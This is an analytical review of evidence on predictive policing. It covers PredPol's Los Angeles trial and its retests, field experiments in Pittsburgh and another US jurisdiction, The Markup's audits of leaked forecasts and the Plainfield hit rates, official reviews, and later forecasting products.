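In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used arrest records from the trial to check whether the algorithm had changed whom police arrested. The table gives their counts of Black, Latino and white people arrested. They scaled up the algorithm's figures for North Hollywood, which had fewer algorithm days than analyst days.

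| | Foothill | North Hollywood | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the whole division, analyst's map | 1,016 | 1,614 | 2,840 |
| Arrests in the whole division, algorithm's map | 1,092 | 1,531 | 2,702 |
| Arrests in the analyst's boxes | 33 | 34 | 102 |
| Arrests in the algorithm's boxes | 61 | 57 | 208 |
| Black share of arrests in the analyst's boxes | 6% | 26% | 70% |
| Black share of arrests in the algorithm's boxes | 15% | 26% | 76% |
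| Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's boxes | 14.9 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes | 8.5 | 5.6 | 10.7 |

The researchers compared the ethnic shares of arrests within each division and combined the results. For whole divisions, the p-value was 0.70, meaning that if the choice of map made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 70% of the time. For arrests inside the boxes, the p-value was 0.40. Both values are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so neither result is evidence that the algorithm changed the ethnic mix of arrests.

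Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled, from 169 to 326, while the totals for whole divisions changed little. Brantingham and colleagues suggest this was because the algorithm chose places with more crime. The algorithm's boxes had fewer arrests per recorded crime in Foothill and a similar number in the other two divisions.

The crime counts behind those rates include 714 crimes in the algorithm's boxes in Foothill. That is far too many for boxes that covered 0.38% of the division, even with all types of crime included. Mohler and colleagues counted 346 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars in the whole division on the days when officers had the algorithm's map, and only 22 of them were inside the boxes. The count of 714 probably includes crimes from other days, but the paper does not explain it. The result for arrests per crime is therefore less reliable than the result for ethnic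 shares.

The result for ethnic shares depends on a small number of arrests. In Southwest, which had most of the arrests in boxes, the Black share rose from 70% to 76%. By the usual calculation, the true change could be anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17. The divisions as a whole had thousands of arrests, but only 6% of arrests on algorithm days took place in a box, so even a large effect inside the boxes would barely show in the totals.

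Arrests made up only 1.6% of the roughly 1.5 million contacts that Los Angeles officers had with the public each year, and the analysis leaves out stops, searches and brief detentions. Brantingham and colleagues thought it improbable that such encounters had increased without a matching rise in arrests. But arrests did rise inside the boxes, so stops there may well have risen too.

The published version of the paper by Brantingham and colleagues discloses that Mohler, like Brantingham, was a co-founder and director of PredPol, so both men had an interest in the result. The paper also includes the counts, which allowed others to check its tests.

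### A retest with arrest rates

Isaac retested the results and objected to counting arrests for all types of crime, since PredPol forecast only three types of property crime. In Foothill, about 41% of arrests during the trial were for minor offences such as drug possession and loitering, and about 11% were for property crimes. These figures are a good reason to count all arrests, because an officer who goes to a box because of burglaries can arrest someone there for carrying drugs, and a count limited to burglary would miss that arrest.

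Isaac also argued that the counts were misleading because the ethnic groups differ in size. Isaac converted the arrests in boxes to rates per 100,000 residents of each group, repeated the test, and found a significant difference (p = 0.001). Isaac concluded that PredPol might have increased arrests of Black residents in particular.

This conclusion comes from a statistical mistake. A division has the same population on algorithm days and analyst days, so dividing arrests by population cannot change the ratio between the two. The result changed because Isaac used rates in a test that requires counts. If a division had 6,000 Black residents, nine arrests would become a rate of 150 per 100,000, and the test would treat them as 150 separate arrests. When Isaac tested Black arrest rates alone, the p-value was 0.0003, but the same test on the actual counts gives about 0.5.

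However, the counts do not rule out a racial effect. Across the three divisions, arrests of Black people in boxes rose 122%, from 82 to 182, while arrests of Latino and white people rose 66%, from 87 to 144. Within each division, the numbers are too small to tell whether this difference is more than chance.

### Bias that both maps share

The Los Angeles trial could have missed label bias even with many more arrests, because it compared one map of recorded crime with another. Suppose two neighbourhoods, A and B, have equal offending, but three quarters of the police records come from A. An algorithm and an analyst who both follow the records will each put 15 of their 20 boxes in A. Suppose also that, over some period, officers make one arrest in each of the analyst's boxes and two in each of the algorithm's, because the algorithm picks busier corners.

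| | Boxes in A | Boxes in B | Arrests in A | Arrests in B | A's share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's map | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Algorithm's map | 15 | 5 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Map that follows offending | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Comparing the two real maps gives the same result that Brantingham and colleagues found, with more arrests in the boxes but no change in the makeup of those arrested. The bias in the records affects both maps equally, so it shows up only when they are compared with the map that follows offending. The unchanged makeup also hides a difference in burden, since the switch to the algorithm adds 15 arrests in A and only 5 in B.

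Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not indicate whether the arrests were biased to begin with. Mohler and colleagues note that victims underreport all three target crimes, and that this affected both maps. Random assignment makes the comparison between the maps fair, but it does not correct the records used for both.

The design also tends to hide feedback. If patrols on an algorithm day produced extra crime records, the analyst would see them on the next day's map. The algorithm also trained on records from both kinds of day. Any feedback would therefore affect both groups of days and largely cancel out of the comparison.

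A feedback loop also had little time to develop. Southwest had the algorithm's map on only 117 days, and each forecast used a year of records, so at most about a third of that year's records could reflect patrols that the algorithm had directed. In the *FairSense* simulations, by comparison, unfairness was close to zero at the start and grew over a long run.

However, the algorithm tended to keep choosing the same places. In Southwest, 97% of its boxes appeared again the next day, and 62% were still there 30 days later. Only 27% of the analyst's boxes appeared again the next day an analyst's map was used. If the records overstated crime on a street, the algorithm would probably keep sending officers there for weeks, while the analyst would soon send them elsewhere.

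The choice of crimes also limited the risk of feedback, because victims reported most of them and the model did not use arrests. Brantingham and colleagues warn that there may be reason for pessimism if a force forecasts from arrests or from offences that officers can choose not to pursue.

### Los Angeles before and after PredPol

A comparison over time can in principle detect gradual changes that cancel out in a day-by-day trial. Isaac divided the small census areas in each division into four groups by how much crime police had recorded there before adopting PredPol, then compared monthly arrests per 100,000 residents before and after adoption. In the group with the most recorded crime, arrests of Black residents rose by 47.5% in Foothill, 38% in Southwest and 55.5% in North Hollywood. Arrests of Latino residents rose by 25%, 45% and 44% respectively. Arrests of white residents rose by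 48% in Foothill and 37% in North Hollywood but fell in Southwest.

Isaac interpreted this as PredPol amplifying older enforcement patterns. But the analysis has no comparison with divisions that did not use PredPol, so a citywide change in arrests could have produced the same result. The figures also seem to contain an error. The dissertation gives the same rise for Black residents of both Foothill and North Hollywood, from 427 to 644 arrests per 100,000, but reports a different percentage increase for each.

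In a separate analysis, Isaac tested whether PredPol's arrival had changed how officers recorded property crime. People who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits, whereas each digit from 0 to 9 should come last in about a tenth of large, genuine counts. Using 59 months of local crime counts, Isaac measured how far the last digits departed from this even spread. Isaac then used a before-and-after regression to estimate whether the departures jumped when the trial began and whether their trend changed after it ended.

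The departures were larger during the trial in all three divisions, but none of the increases was statistically significant. In North Hollywood, they grew after the trial. Isaac calls this trend significant at the 5% level, but the results table supports only the weaker 10% level. Low digits are also common wherever police record only a few crimes a month, even if nobody alters the counts. The regression is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, and it does not test whether PredPol changed arrests.

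### Patrols compared with ordinary policing in Pittsburgh

An experiment in Pittsburgh avoided one limit of the Los Angeles trial by comparing targeted patrols with ordinary policing, instead of comparing two ways of choosing targets. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill ran it with the city's police for a year from November 2017 and reported it in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020). The patrols were aimed at serious violence outside the home (murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault).

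The researchers split each of the city's six police zones into halves of similar size with similar numbers of past violent crimes. A random draw decided which half would get targeted patrols first, and the halves swapped every week. Forecasting models chose six hotspots a week in each half, but police received only the list for the half whose turn it was. The hotspots on the other list got ordinary policing, so the researchers could compare crime there with crime in the patrolled hotspots. The hotspots patrolled at any one time covered 0.5% of the city, and each got an average of 35.5 minutes of targeted patrol a day.

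Before the experiment, the researchers tested ten forecasting methods on five years of Pittsburgh records. For lists of cells covering up to 3% of the city, the most accurate way to forecast serious violence was to average the past year's violent crimes in each cell. A more complicated self-exciting model, of the kind Mohler and colleagues had introduced, was one of the two methods that performed relatively poorly.

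The simple average kept producing the same places, so the researchers used it to select only half of the hotspots, which they called chronic. They selected the other half, which they called temporary, with a neural network trained on past crimes and emergency calls to predict where violence would rise above its usual level. Over the year, the temporary hotspots covered 9.0% of the city's area and the chronic ones 1.8%. The combined list captured about 1.5 percentage points less of the city's serious violent crime than the average alone would have, but an error in the records for one place was less likely to keep officers there all year.

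Police recorded 24 fewer serious violent crimes in the patrolled hotspots than in the comparison hotspots, a reduction of 25%. There were also 25 fewer non-white victims, a reduction of 40%. Only foot patrols had a measurable effect. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no sign that crime had moved to neighbouring cells. Heavy patrols can therefore protect residents from violence as well as subject them to more police attention, and a study of arrests alone would miss this benefit.

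Police analysts also counted arrests during the patrols and for 30 minutes after each one, and found four in more than 24,000 patrols. Two were for minor drug offences, and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. The patrols clearly did not lead to many arrests, but four are too few to compare by race, and the researchers did not count stops or measure how residents felt about the patrols.

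Fitzpatrick and colleagues attribute this to how officers behaved in the hotspots, where department policy was to talk to residents and avoid strict enforcement of minor offences. In Los Angeles, officers decided for themselves what to do in the algorithm's boxes, and there were 326 arrests there, though some may have had nothing to do with the targeted patrols. The harm from a biased forecast therefore depends partly on what officers are ordered to do. Officers who make few arrests for minor offences also add fewer discovered incidents to the records, which weakens the feedback loop.

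The researchers left drug offences and arrests out of the models, and chose serious violence partly because reports of it depend less on whether police are nearby. They acknowledge that unreported crimes were missing from their data, so uneven reporting could have put hotspots in the wrong places, as it did in the Bogotá simulation. The experiment measured the effect of patrols in the places selected using the models, but did not test whether the selection was fair.

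### PredPol boxes that officers stopped receiving

To measure how being a PredPol box affects a place, a researcher needs to compare it with similar places that officers did not receive as boxes. An ordinary comparison fails because the boxes already had more recorded crime. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) addresses this problem in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where PredPol chose 24 boxes for each district and shift.

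Until November 2019, the software based its daytime boxes on thefts from cars, car thefts, robberies, assaults and calls about gunshots. On 20 November, the agency added burglaries of homes and businesses, and officers began to receive boxes based on the longer list. The software kept calculating boxes from the old list, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare the old-list boxes from before the change, when officers received them, with those from after it, when they did not.

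Many boxes on the old list were also on the new one, so Jabri adjusted for whether a place was on the new list. Jabri also adjusted for permanent differences between places, recent crime in each box, and changes over time in each district. The official in charge of PredPol said the change had come about randomly, and officers had no obvious way to notice it. The results could still be off if winter affects the riskiest boxes differently from other places in the same district, because the old boxes were in use from May to November and out of use from November to March.

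When officers received a box, recorded serious property and violent crime there fell by about 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30% of the average. The margin of error is wide, from almost no effect to a fall of 5.8. Crime also fell in the larger area formed by each box and its eight neighbours, so it had not simply moved to the neighbouring boxes. A second method, comparing boxes just above and just below the estimated cut-off for the list, also showed a fall.

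The effects on arrests differed by race. In the table, the expected figure is Jabri's estimate of how many arrests there would have been if officers had not received the box.

| Arrests per 1,000 boxes per shift | White, expected | White, change | Black, expected | Black, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violence, in the box | 0.41 | −82% | 0.99 | −8% |
| Serious violence, box and neighbours | 0.94 | −68% | 1.95 | +24% |
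| Serious property crime, in the box | 0.55 | −100% | 1.27 | −70% |

For serious violence, the racial gap in arrests widened mainly because police arrested fewer white people. The difference between the changes in white and Black arrests was statistically significant for the larger area (p = 0.019) but not for the box alone (p = 0.085). The 24% increase in arrests of Black people was not significant by itself. For property crime, there was no significant racial difference. The 100% fall in white arrests shows that these estimates depend on few arrests.

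In traffic incidents, however, where officers have more discretion, they made more arrests of Black people when they received a box. The increase was disproportionate compared with the change for white people (p = 0.047).

Jabri considers these results consistent with racially disproportionate enforcement that worsens when a place is designated a box. This is a natural reading of the traffic arrests. For violence, patrols may also have deterred white offenders more than Black offenders, and arrest counts cannot separate the two explanations. The jurisdiction did not track its patrol cars, so Jabri measured the effect of assigning officers a box, without knowing how long they spent in it.

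The Los Angeles and Jabri results are compatible. Brantingham and colleagues tested whether boxes chosen by an algorithm led to a different ethnic mix of arrests than boxes chosen by an analyst, while Jabri studied the effect of making a place a box at all. Both results would be expected if targeted patrols widen racial gaps however a force chooses the targets.

### Other trials and the problem of small numbers

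Results on crime from other cities are mixed. Ratcliffe (2020) reports that property crime fell in Philadelphia when marked cars patrolled the predicted areas, but the grid cells were so small that the experiment had trouble getting enough statistical power to detect a real effect. Isaac cites a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no significant change in property crime. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* reports that the Los Angeles police department's inspector general found too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime. The department dropped the product in 2020.

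Field trials of predictive policing are difficult because very little crime occurs in each patrol box. In the Los Angeles trial, the boxes the algorithm chose contained only 81 of the target crimes across all three divisions on the days when officers patrolled them. Comparing arrests by race is even harder because researchers must divide a small number of arrests among several groups. A trial with enough data to detect a fall in crime across a city can still have far too little to detect a change in the ethnic mix of arrests inside the boxes.

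### How patrols changed the records

These studies also provide evidence on the feedback loop, because they show how patrols changed the records that later forecasts would use. Patrols add records in the urn model and most of the simulations, but the field studies mostly found that patrols reduced records of crimes that victims report. In Pittsburgh's chronic hotspots, recorded violence was 24% lower in weeks with targeted patrols. A cell that got such patrols every second week would have about 12% fewer records over a year. This would lower its one-year average by the same amount and make it slightly less likely to stay on the list.

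The Los Angeles trial gives a similar hint. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of the target crimes on days when officers had the analyst's map and 3.9% on days when they had the algorithm's. A difference this small could easily be chance, but there is no sign that patrols led police to record more burglaries and car thefts in the boxes.

Jabri found effects that could either raise or lower a place's later forecasts. Calls about gunshots, which were among the software's inputs, increased by about 0.58 per 1,000 boxes per shift when officers received a box. This estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.07 to 1.09. Officers may have heard shots, or residents may have been more willing to call with police nearby. Serious crime fell by about five times as much as gunshot calls rose, so being a box probably lowered a place's later forecasts overall.

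Deterrence may therefore lower reported crime by more than the extra recording assumed in simulations raises it. But all these studies measured crime using police records, so some of the apparent deterrence could be people reporting fewer crimes.

The evidence is less reassuring for offences that officers discover themselves. Jabri found that recorded traffic incidents rose by about 0.78 per 1,000 boxes per shift, compared with an average of 1.7, but the increase was significant only at the 10% level. The jurisdiction did not use traffic incidents to choose its boxes, so the increase did not affect later forecasts.

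## Audits of predictions sent to police forces

The Los Angeles trial and the other field studies covered a few forces, and PredPol did not publish the forecasts it sent to the rest. In 2021, journalists obtained millions of these forecasts and examined who lived in the predicted locations. Two years later, they compared one city's forecasts with the crimes its police later recorded. Official bodies have also reviewed place-based forecasting, mainly to find out whether officers followed the forecasts and whether crime fell.

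### The leaked forecasts

PredPol stored daily reports for dozens of customers on a server without a password, and a page on the Los Angeles police website linked to it. The technology news site Gizmodo found the server and, with The Markup, analysed 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions. Each prediction gave a 500-by-500-foot box, a date, a patrol shift and a type of crime. Some customers were not police forces, including one that used the software to forecast oil theft in Venezuela and another that used it to forecast protests in Bahrain.

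The journalists kept only US city and county forces with at least six months of data. They removed predictions dated outside the period when each force said it had used the product. This left 5.9 million predictions for 38 jurisdictions between February 2018 and January 2021.

To find out who lived near the boxes, the journalists matched each box with a census block group, a cluster of blocks that usually has 600 to 3,000 residents. Block groups were the smallest areas for which the Census Bureau had recent figures on race and income. Within each jurisdiction, the journalists compared the 5% of block groups that had the most predictions with the 5% that had the fewest. The top 5% was one block group in Jacksonville, Texas, and 125 in Los Angeles.

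### Race and income in the most targeted areas

The table shows how many of the 38 jurisdictions had each pattern. The counts are minimums, because The Markup repeated the calculations with the high and low ends of the census estimates and reported the lowest result.

| | Black residents | Latino residents | White residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's share was above average in the most targeted areas | 25 | 21 | 8 |
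| Group's share was above average in the least targeted areas | 6 | 7 | 28 |
| Most of the group lived in areas with fewer predictions than the median | 4 | 7 | 20 |

If predictions had no relation to race, a group's share of residents in the most targeted areas would be above average in about half of the jurisdictions, or 19. White residents' share was above average in far fewer than 19, and Latino residents' share was above average in close to 19. The clearest pattern is therefore that white areas received few predictions.

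Households earning less than $45,000 a year were over-represented in the areas the software targeted most in 27 jurisdictions, while those earning more than $200,000 were over-represented in only eight. In ten jurisdictions, the software predicted crime nearly every day in blocks with public housing.

The overall relationship behind these differences between the extremes is fairly weak. The Markup calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the number of predictions in a block group and the make-up of its population. The median correlation across the jurisdictions was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents, −0.26 for white residents and 0.27 for low-income households. The number of predictions was therefore correlated with poverty at least as strongly as with race.

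Block groups may hide part of the pattern, because they averaged 28 blocks and a PredPol box is about the size of one block. The journalists therefore compared blocks within 135 block groups, only 2% of those in the study. The populations of these block groups had changed little since the 2010 census, the latest with figures for single blocks. In 89 of them, the block with the most predictions had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the median block. In one mostly white part of Northridge, Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block where almost all residents were Latino.

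Ten jurisdictions did not follow the general trend. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many boxes covered the car parks of shops and sports fields in wealthy white neighbourhoods. The method counted these boxes as predictions about the people living nearby, although officers sent there would mostly meet shoppers and visitors.

### Missing patrol data and the company's reply

The Markup could not establish whether officers acted on the predictions. Its journalists filed more than 100 public records requests, but only 11 forces supplied usable arrest data. In those places, arrest rates in predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction. Officers may have ignored the predictions, or their visits may have made no difference to arrests.

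In all 11 places, the most targeted areas had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. This fits The Markup's conclusion that the software at best reproduced existing patterns of policing, but higher crime in those areas could also explain the difference.

Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said Jacksonville had mistakenly set up too many shifts, which produced extra predictions. The journalists kept these because the force had received them. He also said that at least 20 forces' files included test reports generated after they had stopped using the product. The journalists had already removed predictions from outside the dates when forces used the product, and MacDonald did not take up their offer to check those dates.

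On the racial pattern, MacDonald said that the software had no information about who lived in an area. He said any areas that received more boxes did so because people there "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". In 2018, researchers led by one of PredPol's founders had estimated that the algorithm would give Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. They had also found a way to narrow the gap with some loss of accuracy. MacDonald said the company had not adopted it because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

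### Unequal exposure and wrong forecasts

If officers followed predictions skewed towards Black, Latino and poor areas, residents there would meet more police. To show that the predictions were wrong, The Markup would have needed evidence that offending in those areas was lower than forecast, and it had no measure of offending.

MacDonald's explanation is inconclusive because a high rate of reporting does not necessarily mean a high rate of crime. In a 2012 report that The Markup cites, the Bureau of Justice Statistics found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes than white and higher-income victims. The journalists would have needed crime reports from all 38 jurisdictions and local reporting rates to find out how much of the skew these differences in reporting could explain.

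Predictions are more suspect when they cover offences that officers discover themselves. PredPol had responded to the Oakland study by saying that its product did not forecast drug crime, but the leaked files contained nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences for Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald said the company advised forces against including such offences but left the decision to them. Piscataway was also one of the ten exceptions to the racial trend, partly because many of its boxes concerned drink-driving and traffic on main roads. The town's total therefore does not show whether its drug predictions fell mainly in minority areas.

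### Plainfield's forecasts and the crimes that followed

An accuracy test needs to exclude boxes that officers visited, because a visit may prevent the predicted crime. Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, was the only jurisdiction to supply more than two days of patrol data. The data showed so few visits to the boxes that the journalists first assumed some records were missing. Police officials then said the force had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols.

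The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes a test of predictions sent to police. Between 25 February and 18 December 2018, the software issued 80 predictions a day, or 23,760 in total. The journalists excluded 129 predictions because officers had visited the predicted areas. They counted each remaining prediction as correct if police recorded a crime of the predicted type in that area during the specified shift, which lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes. They enlarged each area to 600 by 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

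Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions were correct, or less than half a percent. The software predicted 34 of the 336 recorded crimes of the relevant types, or 10%. When the journalists counted crimes of any type, 18% of the predictions matched one.

Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police told the journalists, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), the force's contract listed fees of $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for the second. Guarino thought the money might have done more good in a summer mentoring programme. But the company's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. Guarino did not know of the successful prediction the sergeant described. The patrol records support Guarino's account, since officers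 visited only about one box in 180.

### What hit rate to expect

The software's success rate was below 1%, but even a perfect forecaster would have scored low because the software issued far more predictions than there were crimes. For the two largest categories, the table compares the results with the best possible score and the score expected from boxes placed at random.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
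|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Recorded crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Recorded crimes that matched a prediction | 20 | 8 |
| Share of predictions that were correct | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Best possible share, at one prediction per crime | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Share expected from random boxes | 0.05% | 0.04% |

The best possible share was somewhat higher, because shifts overlapped and one crime could match several predictions. For example, the 20 robberies and assaults matched 32 predictions. If every crime had matched predictions at that rate, the maximum for this category would have been about 4%.

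The last row is based on the size of the city and the number of recorded crimes. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so an enlarged box covers about 1/470 of the city. Police recorded 139 robberies and aggravated assaults in 297 days, or about 0.22 per shift. A randomly placed box would therefore contain one of these crimes in about 0.05% of shifts.

The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than someone throwing darts at a map, which is about right for burglary. The software did about twice as well as chance for burglary, a difference based on eight crimes, and about 12 times as well as chance for robbery and assault.

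Beating chance is too easy a standard, however, because any officer who knows a city can do it. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years took place on 4.5% of blocks. Those blocks had about 11 times the average number of incidents, so a list of the busiest blocks might have performed as well in Plainfield as the software did. The comparison is rough, since the Seattle researchers identified the busiest blocks after the incidents had happened. A fair test would compare the software with a map of Plainfield's past crimes or an analyst's choices, as Mohler and colleagues did in Los Angeles and Kent.

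### A low hit rate and a biased ranking

The hit rate measures how often a predicted crime takes place. A ranking is biased if it places some areas too high for the amount of offending there. A forecast can have a low hit rate without being biased, and it can be biased even if its hit rate is high.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and any box in either has a 1% chance of containing a robbery during a shift. A list with 50 boxes in each district will have a hit rate of about 1%. A list with 90 boxes in the first district and 10 in the second will have about the same hit rate, even though the first district will get nine times as many patrols.

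Scoring the lists against police records can give the biased list a higher score. If police learn of 60% of robberies in the first district and 40% in the second, the even list scores 0.50% and the biased, uneven list scores 0.58%. Plainfield's crime reports have this weakness because they include only crimes known to police, and they do not show whether a member of the public or an officer on patrol discovered each one.

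Comparing hit rates between neighbourhoods would be more informative. If boxes in mostly Black areas had a lower hit rate than those in mostly white areas, the software would be overpredicting in the Black areas, at least for recorded crime. The Markup did not make this comparison, and 34 matched crimes would have been too few for a reliable answer.

Forecasts with a low hit rate can still harm residents if officers follow them. At 0.6%, about 179 of every 180 visits would not coincide with a robbery or assault. David Weisburd, a criminologist who had reviewed the 2011 paper behind PredPol's method, told The Markup that sending police to places without crime is "destructive" because bad things can happen when they arrive. In a city where most boxes are in poor or minority areas, their residents bear most of this harm.

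### The Los Angeles inspector general's review

In 2018, the civilian board that oversees the Los Angeles police asked its inspector general to examine the department's data-driven programmes. By then, the department used PredPol only to forecast car theft and theft from cars. The software drew on ten years of crime data, up from one year in the earlier trial.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) reports that officers spent 41% more hours in PredPol boxes in 2018 than in 2017, and that vehicle crime fell by 3%. But the department had two systems for measuring those hours, and their figures differed widely. For 2018, one recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area and 9 in the Harbor area, while the other recorded 901 and 373. The inspector general therefore drew no firm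 conclusion about whether the software reduced crime.

The reviewers also used vehicle location data to study all 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes in January 2019. About 74% lasted less than a minute, so most were probably officers driving past. The two boxes with the most visiting time contained police buildings, and other busy boxes covered shopping centres and major junctions. The Markup found that Los Angeles received just over a thousand predictions a day. At that rate, officers averaged less than one visit per prediction.

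The inspector general concluded that the effect on communities appeared limited and that the boxes with the most visits were in business areas, not residential ones. This does not contradict The Markup's findings, because The Markup counted the boxes the software recommended, while the inspector general counted visits and did not compare the boxes with the race or income of residents. The short visits suggest that any feedback loop in Los Angeles was weak, because an officer who drives past in 30 seconds is unlikely to discover a crime.

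The review also covered Operation LASER, which listed people whom police considered repeat violent offenders and marked zones for extra patrols. Police staff chose the zones themselves. In seven areas of the city, results for violent crime were better inside the zones than outside, and in six they were the same or worse. Up to a third of the recorded patrol time came from vehicles parked at police buildings within the zones.

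The inspector general recommended independent evaluations and regular public reports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD’s data-driven culture under scrutiny amid scandal over fake gang identifications* (2020), the LAPD scrapped LASER in 2019 and changed how it used PredPol, which it dropped the following year.

### A national review of the evidence

The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) summarises a 2024 workshop at which Youngsub Lee of University College London presented a systematic review. Lee and colleagues found 161 studies of place-based forecasting that reported numerical results. In 155 of them, researchers only tested forecasts on past data. The other six tested forecasts in real police work using random assignment, and their results ranged from no effect on crime to a moderate reduction.

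Lee's classification shows that only three of the six also checked whether crime had moved elsewhere, although the R Street Institute, a think tank, writes in its July 2026 review that all six did. Lee's review did not examine racial bias, so it does not help determine whether forecasts overstate crime in over-policed areas.

At the same workshop, Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist who has run field trials of forecasting, argued that critics should compare forecasts with what police already do, not with an ideal or with no policing. Sergeants have always sent extra officers to places they considered risky, and their choices can be biased and are harder to inspect than a forecast. This is a good argument for measuring software against existing practice, but as in the Los Angeles trial, the comparison can miss a bias that both share.

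### What became of PredPol

PredPol grew out of work by Los Angeles police and university researchers and became a company in 2012. Early customers reported encouraging results. In a 2013 pilot in Atlanta, for example, crime fell by 8% and 9% in the two zones with the software and rose elsewhere, and the force then extended the software to the whole city. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the software, since the zones may have differed in other ways.

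In 2020, Santa Cruz, the Californian city where the company began, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. When The Markup contacted the 38 forces in its 2021 study, 13 replied, and 11 of those had stopped using the product. Piscataway's police chief called it "a useless tool". Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they already knew what it predicted, such as shoplifting at a local shopping centre. Police in Decatur, Georgia, still liked it and used it to help decide where to patrol.

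The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and began selling more general software for managing patrols. In 2022, it offered police in San Ramon, California, three packages. Only the most expensive included automatic patrol recommendations, and San Ramon bought the cheapest.

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detection system, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to a product called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's forecasting code. It had acquired another crime-forecasting product, HunchLab, in 2018.

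### Forecasting products in 2025 and 2026

The R Street Institute finds that police have largely moved away from stand-alone forecasting products, while suppliers now build forecasts into broader software. Spitler (2026) notes in *Fighting Pre-Crime?* that one such supplier, the data analysis company Palantir, has sold its Gotham platform to police with assurances that it can pinpoint where crime may happen.

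ResourceRouter continues the patrol-box approach most directly. SoundThinking (2025) announced that the product's customer count more than doubled in 2024, and named East Chicago and South Bend in Indiana as users. The Atlas of Surveillance, a database of police technology, also lists the Worcester Police Department in Massachusetts as a user. SoundThinking attributed the growth to new features, but some of the new customers may have been former Geolitica customers. The customer count also does not show how many forces follow the forecasts, because supervisors can use the software to set their own patrol zones.

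SoundThinking's product page for *ResourceRouter* describes several safeguards against the errors that critics found in earlier systems. The software forecasts gunfire, homicide, aggravated assault, robbery, burglary, car theft and other theft. It does not forecast minor offences, records of which depend more on where officers patrol. It also uses data such as weather, events and the locations of places that sell alcohol, and it limits how often officers return to the same place.

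Leaving out minor offences removes many incidents that police discovered themselves from the data, and the limit on repeat patrols should weaken any feedback loop. Neither measure corrects for differences in how often victims report crime, which caused all the errors in the Bogotá simulation. Gunfire may need separate treatment, because a city that has acoustic sensors only in some districts and uses their alerts as crime data will record more gunfire there even if shootings are equally common elsewhere.

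SoundThinking says third parties provide objective assessments of its ResourceRouter system, but the product page gives no results from them. The Markup studied another company's forecasts from 2018 to 2021, so its findings do not apply directly to ResourceRouter. SoundThinking says it logs the data each model uses, the forecasts it produces, and the time, place and tactics of patrols. An auditor could use those logs and local crime reports to check whether forecast boxes in some neighbourhoods have lower hit rates than those in others, but the check would cover only recorded crime.

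## Document reviews, interviews and the legal response

Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, started with police records, whereas the audits of PredPol started with its forecasts and examined who lived in the areas they targeted. They looked for American police forces that official investigators had found to be acting unlawfully or with racial bias, and checked whether those forces were building or using forecasting software at about the same time. If so, records of unlawful policing could have gone into the forecasts.

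### Official findings and forecasting systems

Data specialists use "dirty data" to mean records that are missing, wrong or inconsistently coded. Richardson and colleagues widened the term to include records that come from corrupt, biased or unlawful policing. Their definition covers the record of an arrest for drugs that an officer planted, and the record of a serious assault that a supervisor downgraded to improve the crime figures.

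The researchers found 13 cities and counties where histories of police misconduct and predictive software overlapped. Their evidence of misconduct came from government investigations, court rulings and consent decrees, which are court-supervised settlements in which a force agrees to reform. Settlements do not establish guilt, but the researchers treated the findings behind them as substantiated because an investigation normally comes first. Their information about the software came from company publications, local government records, published studies and news reports.

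| Place | Official finding and period | Forecasting system | Evidence that police data reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | Biased stops and arrests, excessive force, 2010–2016 | County pilots, city system planned | Unclear |
| Boston | Discriminatory stop and frisk, 2007–2010 | Review of police teams, 2009 | Used data from 2000–2009 |
| Chicago | Unconstitutional and biased use of force, 2011–2016 | RTMDx and a list of people | Both used arrests and other police data |
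| Ferguson | Discriminatory stops and arrests, 2007–2016 | HunchLab, in the surrounding county | Unclear |
| Maricopa County | Biased stops and arrests, 2007–2011 and 2014–2017 | Several, in four cities | Unclear |
| Miami | Excessive use of firearms, 2008–2011 | IBM, HunchLab | IBM system used past crime data |
| Milwaukee | Biased stop and frisk, since 2008 | County grant for data-driven policing | Unclear |
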